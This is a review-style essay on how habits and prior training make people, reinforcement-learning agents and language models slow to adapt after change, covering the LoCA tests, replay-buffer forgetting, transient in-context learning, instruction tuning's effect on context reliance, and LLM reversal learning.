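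People can also reconsider a habit without moving. In *The role of habit in travel behaviour*, Davis describes a randomised trial by Eriksson and colleagues (2008) with 71 car users. All of them kept travel diaries, and some also received help planning their journeys. After the planning, how much people drove was less closely related to the strength of their car habit and more closely related to their sense of moral obligation. Drivers with both a strong habit and a strong sense of obligation were more likely to cut down on driving than those who were weak in both.

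These field studies mostly measure how people travel, which is a poor guide to whether they are thinking about it. *Analysis on context change and repetitive travel mode choices* gives more direct evidence, from an experiment that traced how people reached repeated travel decisions. It concludes that travellers settle on decision rules in a stable setting, and that a change of setting can make them compare the relevant information again. However, the thesis *Habit Discontinuity and Travel Choices* reports interviews with 29 commuters, who gave reasons for how they travelled and described neither habitual choices nor breaks in their habits. That is only weak evidence against habit, because people can easily supply reasons for something they do without thinking.

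There is little new experimental evidence on search itself. *Considering Habit in Research on Travel Mode Choice* (Havlíčková and Zámečník, 2020), a review of the field, still cites the original 1997 studies for the claim that habit makes people less likely to take in information about alternatives. It also concludes from those studies that people can overcome the effect only temporarily.

A change in behaviour can also be temporary. The package in Stuttgart no longer had a significant effect at the next survey, about four weeks later. *Old habits die hard* (2015), a study of staff whose office had moved, found that people changed how they travelled before their old habit had disappeared. The old habit weakened gradually while the new one grew.

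## Reinforcement-learning agents after one part of the environment changes

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) built the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for artificial agents, which resembles the devaluation experiments with rats. An agent first learns a task with two goals. The researchers then lower the reward for one goal and confine the agent to the area around it while it learns of the change. Finally, they test whether the agent behaves differently in places it has not visited since the change.

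### Why one reward changes almost every route

The simplest version uses a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, with the goals T1 and T2 at opposite ends.

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only near T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In phase 2, a one-way passage keeps the agent near T1. It can learn the new reward there, but it has to remember everything else.

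A future reward loses 3% of its value for each step it takes to reach, so a reward 12 steps away is worth 0.97¹², or about 69%, of its full value. For an agent 12 steps from both goals, T1 is at first worth 4 × 0.69 = 2.8 and T2 is worth 1.4. After the change, T1 is worth only 0.7, so the agent should head for T2 instead. The same is true across most of the grid, because the better goal in each task has twice the reward of the other, which is enough to justify up to 22 extra steps.

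An ideal model-based agent should turn round at once. To measure how far an agent falls short of this, the researchers pause learning at intervals during phase 3, start the agent roughly midway between the goals and record how often it reaches T2 in time. The regret adds up the shortfalls:

LoCA regret = sum of (1 − share of attempts that reach T2) × training steps between tests

If the tests come every 1,000 steps and the shares are 0, 0.5, 0.9 and then always 1, the regret is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) × 1,000 = 1,600. An agent that heads for T2 from the first test has a regret of 0.

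Q-learning, a model-free method, had a regret of 39,520. An agent that learned a model and replanned thoroughly had a regret of 0, even when it learned at a tenth of the speed. The slower learning did not increase its regret, because phases 1 and 2 were long enough for it to finish learning.

Some agents that had a model still adapted poorly. Van Seijen and colleagues compared agents whose models predicted one, two or five steps ahead. The five-step agent learned the second task fastest when it started from scratch, but its LoCA regret was 34,770, against 1,680 for the one-step agent. Its regret without any earlier training was 34,510, so the first two phases had not helped it. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, so the five-step model's predictions reflected the old policy of heading for T1.

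### Failing without a habit

The researchers also tested MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and had achieved record results on Atari games. The task was to drive an underpowered car to one of two goals on a hill. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa, a model-free method, with a best regret of 2,240 compared with 7,300. But it still needed new experience from the rest of the environment.

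Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argued that the size of the regret is a poor measure of adaptivity, because in phase 3 the agent can explore everywhere again, which helps almost any learner improve. They instead measured the reward agents earned during phase 2 from starting points across the whole environment, with learning switched off for the test. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible score.

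PlaNet and DreamerV2 are agents that learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. In a test where they controlled a simulated arm with two targets, both mastered the first task but failed to adapt to the second.

An agent can fail this test without showing habit-like behaviour. In a grid version, only Sarsa repeated its practised response: it kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. Two model-based agents scored lower because they mostly moved back and forth and usually earned nothing. One updated its plans only for the square it was on, and the other used a two-step model with the old policy built into its predictions.

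### Old experience in the replay buffer

PlaNet and DreamerV2 save their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This protects them from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from data it no longer trains on. But after the environment changes, the buffer still contains the old rewards. When Wan and colleagues emptied it at the start of phase 2, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

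Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, measured the interference. With a large buffer, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, although the true reward was 1. A network that minimises squared error would predict 2.5 if it trained on equal numbers of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1, because 2.5 is their average.

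Longer training could therefore slow adaptation in an agent that uses replay, but not in one that stores only a single value. Suppose the buffer keeps everything and the model predicts the average reward. After 1,000 visits to T1 at the old reward, the agent needs 2,000 visits at the new one before the average falls to 2 and the agent stops preferring T1 to T2 from midway between them. After 10,000 old visits, it needs 20,000. The effect stops growing once the buffer is full and starts discarding old samples. This is only a prediction, because the LoCA experiments did not vary how long phase 1 continued after the agent had mastered the task.

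Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose a solution called local forgetting. When a new sample arrives in an area that already has enough samples, the buffer deletes the oldest sample from that area only. A separate network determines which situations are close together by learning, from random exploration, which ones are a single action apart. New samples from T1 then replace old ones from T1, while the samples from T2 stay.

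With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of an older method called Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible score in phase 2. On a small grid, the local buffer needed about 25,600 samples, while the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million. With the two largest ordinary buffers, the agent also adapted for a while, but its performance fell again as it forgot the rest of the grid. Such an agent could therefore seem flexible or inflexible depending on when it was tested.

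*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) shows that the same three kinds of agent adapted when they used separate models for different parts of the environment. These results suggest that the early failures came from how the agents stored and reused experience, and were not an inevitable result of training. But the local-forgetting experiments used small, easily explored environments and changed only the rewards.

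### A ball in an empty room

The LoCA test measures only how the agent uses information, because the agent cannot leave the area around T1 to look for anything. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing information search. Its agent earned an internal reward for reaching situations where its world model's predictions were uncertain. The agent explored an empty virtual arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared.

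The agent took ten times as long to start interacting with a ball added later as with one that was there from the beginning. Mice, by contrast, investigated a new object faster if they had first got used to the empty space. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents that “Self-Reflect” Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023) describes a mouse that quickly approached a ball and kept returning to it over several minutes.

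The ball had been in the agent's view for tens of thousands of steps, but the agent rarely trained on those images. Even 50,000 steps after the ball appeared, at most 9% of the experience in its buffer (50,000 of 550,000 steps) had been collected since then. Kauvar and colleagues argue that the problem reinforces itself, because an agent that has learned little from these images models the ball poorly, chooses poor actions and so collects little useful data about the ball.

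Curious Replay changes which memories the agent trains on. Each one gets a priority:

priority = 10,000 × 0.7^(times replayed) + (prediction error + 0.01)^0.7

Curious Replay trains the agent most on experiences that are new or that its model predicts badly. With it, the agent began interacting with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times as fast as before. In another test, the researchers restricted the movements of three simulated bodies and removed the restrictions after 500,000 steps. By step 750,000, DreamerV2 scored an average of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

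The ball experiment gives better evidence about the effects of earlier training than LoCA does, because the researchers controlled how much experience the agent had of the empty arena. But the agent had not practised any rewarded response there, so that experience was not overtraining. Kauvar and colleagues also note that they did not design Curious Replay for changes in reward like those in LoCA.

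### When forgetting helps

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained the newer DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the robot's motors and cut the buffer from about 150,000 steps to the newest 10,000. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, the agent's average score was 459 with the smaller buffer and 256 with the full one under doubled gravity, and 467 compared with 173 with weaker motors. When gravity rose by only half, discarding old data lowered the score from about 900 to about 716.

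Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared permanent changes with temporary ones. These are the average scores for DreamerV3:

| Change | Trains on full history | Trains on newest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
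| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

An agent that keeps old experience adapts slowly to a lasting change, which can look like rigidity, but that experience helps it if the old conditions return.

How much old data hurts an agent also depends on the learning method. After one motor failed, TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, scored near 800 when it kept all its old data, and discarding old data made no clear difference.

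Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much weight old data should get when an agent estimates one property of its environment:

best weight on old data = (σ²/new) / (M² + σ²/old + σ²/new)

Here "old" and "new" are the numbers of old and new observations, σ² is the variance of the noise in each observation, and M is how far the property has shifted. With 1,000 old observations, 10 new ones and a noise variance of 1, the old data gets a weight of 52% if the property has shifted by 0.3, and 9% if it has shifted by 1.

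Longer training on the old conditions barely changes the best weight for the old data. With a million old observations instead of 1,000, that weight rises by less than half a percentage point for a shift of 0.3. Sampling evenly from the buffer gives the old data a weight of 99% with 1,000 old observations and almost 100% with a million. A learner that knew the size of the shift would therefore have little reason to adapt more slowly after long training. Agents usually don't know the size, so a strong prior after a long stable period could still justify some delay.

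An agent that detects a change must still decide what to forget. In all five runs in which the motors permanently lost half their strength, a detector found the change one episode later. A rule then decided what to forget, using estimates of the shift and of how well the age of data indicated whether it was outdated. It made the better choice in only three of the five runs.

Both studies tested mainly one simulated body, and neither repeated the LoCA reward change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still cites the PlaNet and DreamerV2 results as evidence that an agent can learn a model and plan with it yet fail to revise the right beliefs. It also notes that LoCA tests only one narrow kind of change.

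### Learning slowly and ignoring evidence

Early training can also affect the network itself. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe how agents tend to rely on early experience and ignore useful later evidence. They attribute this primacy bias to training on a growing dataset, which lets the agent overfit to its earliest experiences.

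If an agent replays one random memory after every new step, then over 100,000 steps it will replay the memory from step 100 about seven times on average, but the one from step 50,000 only about 0.7 times. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part of the agent, which consistently improved its performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. Resetting discards learned weights, so the improvement suggests that part of the problem was in the weights.

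Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare (2023) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each to tell two classes of images apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network. Penalizing large weights reduced the loss of plasticity considerably, and repeatedly resetting a small share of little-used units appeared to prevent it.

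These networks classified images rather than choosing actions, and they were trained on a new task each time. The experiment does not show what happens when an agent keeps practising a task it has already mastered.

An agent that has lost plasticity may keep taking an old action because training can no longer change its weights quickly. By contrast, the default network in the simulated agent of Moskovitz and colleagues received a cue but had learned to ignore it, and using the cue would have required no further learning. Loss of plasticity also cannot explain why a language model ignores a document in its prompt, because the model's weights stay fixed while it answers.

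Giving the same network fresh data is one way to tell slow learning from outdated training data. In the gravity and motor experiments, Yang discarded old samples but left the network intact, and the agent recovered, so the network could evidently still learn. Resetting the part that predicts the effects of actions eventually led to similar scores (441 and 440), but performance first fell sharply while that part relearned. The agent had trained for only about 190,000 frames before the change, so these experiments do not rule out a loss of plasticity after much longer training.

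### Goals that persist after new training

An agent can also learn a new goal and still pursue an old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 training objects combined three colours with four shapes. Of the 108 agents, 12 learned one goal each and 96 learned one goal followed by a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

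The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and ran each pair 100 times. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored every object using some of an agent's choices, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

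Shape influenced these choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. After the second stage, the agent was still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to it and learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

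Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences as ten values, one for each feature, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum towards a target.

Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A black cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it in a second stage adds only another 0.5, split equally between black and cross. The final values are 0.75 for cross, 0.5 for red and 0.25 for black. The agent still prefers red to black, although its latest goal was black. If the stages are reversed, it prefers black to red.

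The full method allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. Brown and Young tested it on 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than all the simpler versions Brown and Young tried, and it predicted the choices of two-stage agents even when fitted only to one-stage agents. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Order affected some agents considerably but explained only a small part of the overall variation. Each agent also had only one training run.

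The fact that the 108 agents kept pursuing early goals is not clear evidence of habit-like behaviour. In the second stage, the new goal was the only object in the maze. If the first goal was a red cross and the second a black ring, the agent kept its preference for red crosses without any evidence from the second stage that they no longer earned a reward.

The experiment also did not vary the length of the first stage. In the latent-policy-gradient model, a goal's value stops changing once it reaches the target, so further practice would not make an early goal more persistent.

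## Language models whose use of context rises and then falls during training

A language model can use new information in its prompt only through in-context learning. Training builds this ability, but in several experiments further training weakened it.

### Reading a label or remembering it

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers, the kind of neural network that language models use. They showed each network eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had it label a ninth. Three of the eight pictures showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters and ignore the eight examples.

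Both methods give the right answer in training, so the researchers used two tests to tell them apart. In the in-context test, they picked two characters and labelled them 0 and 1 at random, so memorised labels didn't help and guessing gave 50% accuracy. In the in-weights test, they kept the labels from training but left the ninth character out of the examples, so only memory could help.

In-context learning rose to a peak and then faded, while the score on the in-weights test slowly climbed. The training loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels, kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed in-context learning fade. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million.

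The decline is surprising because the examples always contained the right label, so a network could have solved every training problem from them alone, without memorising anything. Deeper networks also lost the ability to use the examples, as did networks given word representations from Llama language models instead of pictures. These were still labelling exercises, and the researchers did not train any large language models.

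### What replaces in-context learning

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reduced the task to two labelled pictures and a query, and the network to two layers. They also added a test with swapped labels. Suppose one character always had label 24 in training and another always had 25. The test labels the first 25 and the second 24, then gives the first as the query. A network that uses the examples outputs 25, and one that relies on what it learned in training outputs 24.

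Early in training, the network mostly followed the swapped labels, but by the end it gave the old ones even though the new labels were in its context. This fits the definition of habit-like behaviour.

But the network still made some use of the examples. It did little better than chance if the correct label was missing from them. When the label was there, even beside the wrong picture, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It was using what it had memorised to choose between the labels in the examples.

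The switch took place in the network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier items to draw information from. At first, heads in the first layer attached information about each picture to the label that followed it. Heads in the second layer then found the label whose picture matched the query and copied it. Later, the first-layer heads stopped attaching the picture information. The second-layer heads still copied a label, but now they chose the one paired with the query during training.

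The two methods therefore share a second layer, which helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that the network could succeed only by reading the examples, it struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on fixed labels. The memory-based method seems to first build parts that in-context learning can then use.

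But the methods compete for the first layer. The researchers trained one network only on problems that required the memory-based method. Once that method had fully formed, switching to the usual training data did not produce in-context learning.

Singh and colleagues capture both effects in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, training minimises

(in-context error + μ) × memory error + α × (in-context strength × memory strength)

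The last term raises the loss if the model keeps both methods, and μ puts in-context learning at a small disadvantage. In-context learning develops first because it has fewer numbers to learn. If μ is 0.1 and the in-context error has fallen to zero, the first term is still a tenth of the memory error, so training can reduce the loss further by improving memory. If μ is 0, improving memory would not reduce the loss further, so in-context learning stays.

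The disadvantage in the real network seems to come from imperfect matching. The matching picture was normally a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although the comparison network trained on ordinary data had not completely lost the ability by the end of that run.

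### Memory that improves with each sighting

In many tasks, the context is sometimes irrelevant. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe such cases with a gating model, which mixes two predictions:

answer = α × prediction from memory + (1 − α) × prediction from context

The gate α can differ for every input, and training moves it towards whichever prediction has had the smaller error there. The prediction from context never becomes perfect, because some labels in the context are irrelevant. The prediction from memory keeps improving. For an item that always has the same label, a standard estimator gives that label a probability of

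(sightings + ½) / (sightings + half the number of possible labels)

With ten possible labels, the prediction from memory gives the right label a probability of 70% after 10 sightings of an item, 96% after 100 and 99.6% after 1,000. If the prediction from context gives the right label a probability of 95% (an invented figure), memory overtakes context after about 85 sightings. An item that appears once in every 100 examples reaches that point after about 8,500 examples, and one that appears once in every 10,000 reaches it after about 850,000.

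Longer training can therefore keep moving the gate towards memory even when answers are already nearly always right. As in the theory of Keramati and colleagues, this confidence comes from past conditions and can mislead the model when the environment changes. Not every kind of practice need have this effect. In the puzzle experiments discussed later, an agent's well-practised rules resisted contrary evidence no more than its other rules did.

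To test the theory, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on five common and five rare labels. Every network received 50,000 training updates, but the number of different examples varied from 64 to about a million, so the results show the effect of more data rather than longer practice. As the number of examples grew, in-context learning disappeared first for the common labels, so some networks remembered common labels and read rare ones from the context. With 95 rare labels, in-context learning persisted up to a larger number of examples. It did not disappear when the researchers added enough noise to the inputs to make memorising difficult.

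They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, with answers such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kingston". Before fine-tuning, when a prompt stated that a person lived in the imaginary city of Kjheergg, the model always answered Kjheergg. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the city it had memorised during fine-tuning. The original model had no memorised answer to give instead, so this result does not show that fine-tuning made the model use prompts less in general.

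### Ways to preserve it, and a risk

The training data strongly affects how long in-context learning lasts. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 pictures each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each, and the other 1,600 characters with 160 drawings of each. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each character appeared less often.

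Uneven frequencies can also help in-context learning last longer. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. When characters followed this pattern, in-context learning peaked much later and faded slowly. With a far steeper pattern, in-context learning never appeared, because a few characters made up most of the data and the network could memorise them. Singh and colleagues suggest that the variety and uneven frequencies of language may explain why nobody had reported the same loss in large language models.

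L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, stopped the decline in in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained the network. It also left the network with little or no memory of the labels, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Penalising the layers thought to store facts helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not, which supports the idea that memory displaces in-context learning.

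Keeping a model dependent on its context can create a different problem, in which the model learns to copy from that context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a translation model whose fine-tuning prompts contained examples similar to the sentence it had to translate. When given unrelated examples instead, the model sometimes copied one of their translations word for word. In one case, the copied example shared only the word "Iraq" with the new sentence. Another model, fine-tuned with a mix of random, similar and nearly identical examples, translated the same sentence instead of copying. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

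### Instruction tuning raises context reliance, then lowers it

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models' use of the text supplied with a request rose early in instruction tuning and then fell, even though many of the example requests come with a text to work from.

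The researchers tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. During tuning, they measured context reliance, which is how often a model follows the text it receives when that text conflicts with what it learned in training. One test used biographies of 500 real people with some details swapped. Another used 400 questions about invented world events. In a third, the models had to give familiar sayings with new endings, such as "absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "fonder".

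As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its average context reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on the invented events and from 40% to 70% on the sayings, then declined on both. Scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving long after context reliance had started to fall. The pattern appeared with all three models and all three datasets, and instructing the model to prioritise the context did not prevent it.

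Answering from memory is not always a mistake, since a document that says Lyon is the capital of France may be wrong. The sayings are better evidence of a failure, because the user has asked for an unusual ending and no fact is in dispute.

Context reliance here is also close to the context-sensitivity score, because a model will rarely name Lyon as the capital of France unless its context includes that claim.

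Performance on the benchmarks was still improving during the decline, so the decline does not count as overtraining. It often began before the model had finished one pass through the dataset, so repeated examples cannot be the cause. At 35%, Llama2-7B still followed the context slightly more often than before tuning.

### How examples answerable from memory take over

Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by removing examples from the Alpaca data. When they removed the roughly 5% that mentioned countries or capital cities, context reliance on questions about capitals still rose and then fell, so the model was not simply memorising facts related to the test. Context reliance also declined when they kept only examples that came with a context.

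The researchers then removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. This time, context reliance barely fell. The same filter prevented the decline on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the text always contains the answer.

The examples that caused the decline include questions such as which country Lionel Messi plays for, accompanied by an overview of his career. The model can already answer this without the overview. By contrast, it has to read a table of scores to rank the players in it.

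A training step raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. The numbers below are invented:

| Stage of tuning | Example that needs the context | Example answerable from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Early | p = 10%, push of 0.90 towards context | p = 60%, push of 0.40 towards memory |
| Late | p = 98%, push of 0.02 towards context | p = 90%, push of 0.10 towards memory |

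Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples that need the context, so it learns to attend to the context. Once it answers those examples well, they change the model little. Most of the remaining change comes from examples where the model's memory supports the answer more strongly than the context does. The model can become more confident on these by attending less to the context, which makes it more likely to answer from memory when memory and context later disagree.

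Goyal and colleagues prove that in a one-layer transformer, when training adjusts only the attention, reliance on context can rise after one update and fall after the next. They also show that if training can change the weights that store facts, the model starts to memorise the answers to examples that needed the context. As the model gradually becomes able to answer these from memory, the later fall in context reliance could become stronger. In Llama2-7B, attention to the context rose and then fell during tuning. Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers, because attention is hard to interpret in a network with many layers.

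### Missing a sentence that contradicts nothing

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information that does not conflict with its memory. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models about it. Of the eight open models they tested, most missed more of the hidden information after instruction tuning than before.

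The loss of recall depended heavily on the chat template, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. So the model could still find much of what it missed, but it used this ability less with the template, which is how people normally talk to it. With the template, models paid less attention to the user's words and more to the assistant's. When Wang and colleagues raised attention to the user's words by hand, Llama-2-13B-Chat regained some of the lost recall but scored slightly lower on questions that required calculation.

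They did not measure the models during tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether the ability first improved. The researchers do suggest a similar cause. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the requests in three tuning datasets depended strongly on the user's text.

### Training remedies and what they cost

The filter that stopped the decline in context reliance also lowered scores on standard benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried adding examples in which the text contradicts a known fact. When these made up 10% of the data in one experiment with Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies more often, but it did no better on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. It may have learned to distrust familiar answers even when the text supported them. Adjusting only the weights that control attention improved results on the invented events but not on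 the biographies or sayings.

Wang and colleagues kept all the examples but added a special marker to requests that depended on the user's text. To find these requests, they measured a small tuned model's attention to the user's words as it processed each answer. A user can later add the marker to a question when the answer should come from a document. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to general requests on a scale from 1 to 10.

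| Tuning data | Recall of hidden sentence: standard | Recall: with marker | MT-Bench: standard | MT-Bench: with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% | 97.3% | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% | 92.5% | 5.78 | 6.23 |

Across three models and three datasets, the marker improved recall of the hidden sentence in six of nine cases and reading comprehension on SQuAD in all nine, though some of the gains were tiny. MT-Bench scores fell in three cases. The large drop with ShareGPT may be partly because only a small share of its requests depended on the user's text, so the marker may have taught the model the style of those requests as well as the use of context. A user could avoid some of these drops by leaving the marker out of general requests.

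Training only on tasks that require a text harms a model's other abilities much more. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a model that already followed instructions, on question answering and summarisation from supplied texts. Its answers became more faithful to the texts, but its score for following open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop. On one set of requests, the score fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among answers about as long as the original model's.

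The reverse order also caused a loss. Wu and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B to answer from supplied texts and then tuned it on general instructions. During the second stage, its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while its faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The general instructions excluded every example labelled as having a supplied text, so this stage gave the model almost no practice in using one.

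Mixing the two kinds of data helped, but Wu and colleagues got better results by then fine-tuning the model on its own best answers. The model wrote several answers to each request, and automatic judges scored them for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance. Fine-tuning on 8,000 selected answers raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

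### Newer models

The models Goyal and colleagues tested date from 2023, but *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a related weakness in Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 56% when the researchers replaced key names in the supplied text so that it conflicted with the model's knowledge. Accuracy fell to 59% when they added irrelevant passages instead, so the model also used text it should have ignored. Making it rely more on its context could worsen this second problem.

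The researchers address the two problems separately, first discarding sentences that have little to do with the question. A small classifier then uses the model's internal activity to detect which remaining sentences conflict with its knowledge, and fine-tuning teaches the model to attend more to those sentences. On questions that required several steps of reasoning through altered facts, the share of exact answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 50.2% to 89.7%. It also rose on SQuAD, from 44.9% to 55.7%, whereas adding contradictory examples had lowered the accuracy of Goyal's model there. These tests all involve answering questions, so they don't show whether the model became worse at other requests.

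GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar weakness in the Python tests by Cipollone and colleagues. But both, like Qwen3-8B, had finished training, so their weak response to the prompt doesn't show whether they responded better earlier in training. Testing that requires copies of the models saved during training, which companies rarely release for their strongest models. Wang and colleagues left such models out of their comparison because they could not get versions from before instruction tuning.

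## Language models when familiar rules are reversed

Researchers who lack copies of a model saved during training can still test the finished model by reversing a rule or contradicting a familiar expectation and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. These tests rarely vary the amount of training, so a failure may come from habit, or instead from a strong prior, the wording of the prompt or weak reasoning.

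### Two planets whose odds swap

In a reversal-learning task, one of two options pays more often until the odds swap without notice. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave this task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. On each of 250 trials, the model chose planet E or V and won or lost 100 coins. The prompt listed every earlier choice and result, and included a warning that the better planet might change several times. The model had to answer with a single letter.

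At any time, planet E had an 80% chance of winning and planet V 20%, or the reverse, or both had 50%. These odds changed once the model had picked the better planet in 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. During a tie, the planet that had recently been worse counted as the better one. On the fixed schedule, the odds always changed in the same order: E better, tie, V better. On the random schedule, either of the other two sets of odds could come next. Each model played each schedule 200 times.

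The researchers measured how often a model chose the same planet again after a win (win-stay) and how often it changed planets after a loss (lose-shift). Here is a made-up run of eight trials:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | E | E | E | V | V | V | V | V |
| Result | win | loss | loss | win | win | loss | win | loss |

The player stayed after all four wins, so win-stay is 100%. The player made another choice after three of the losses and changed planets in one of those three cases, so lose-shift is 33%. If V had become the better planet just before trial 1, the perseveration length would be 3, because the player chose E three more times before trying V.

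All three models stayed after more than 93% of wins. They differed much more after losses:

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
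| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

The human data appear to come from an earlier study, so the people may not have faced exactly the same schedule.

Changing planets less often than people do can be reasonable. Leaving ties aside, a player who is 90% sure that E is better should still be 69% sure after one loss, but only 36% sure after two, so it makes sense to stay after the first loss and leave after the second. DeepSeek's behaviour is harder to defend, because it won fewer times than a player flipping a coin would on average.

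### Similar totals, different flexibility

On the random schedule, Gemini won almost as often as people, but after a reversal it kept choosing the old planet more than three times as long as they did. Wang and colleagues conclude that a high total score can hide rigid adaptation.

In this task, the total number of wins could hardly have revealed it. A player who flips a coin wins 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Even a player who always knew the better planet would win only about 160 to 175 times, and the odds change soon after a player finds it. All the totals except DeepSeek's 84 are close to 125.

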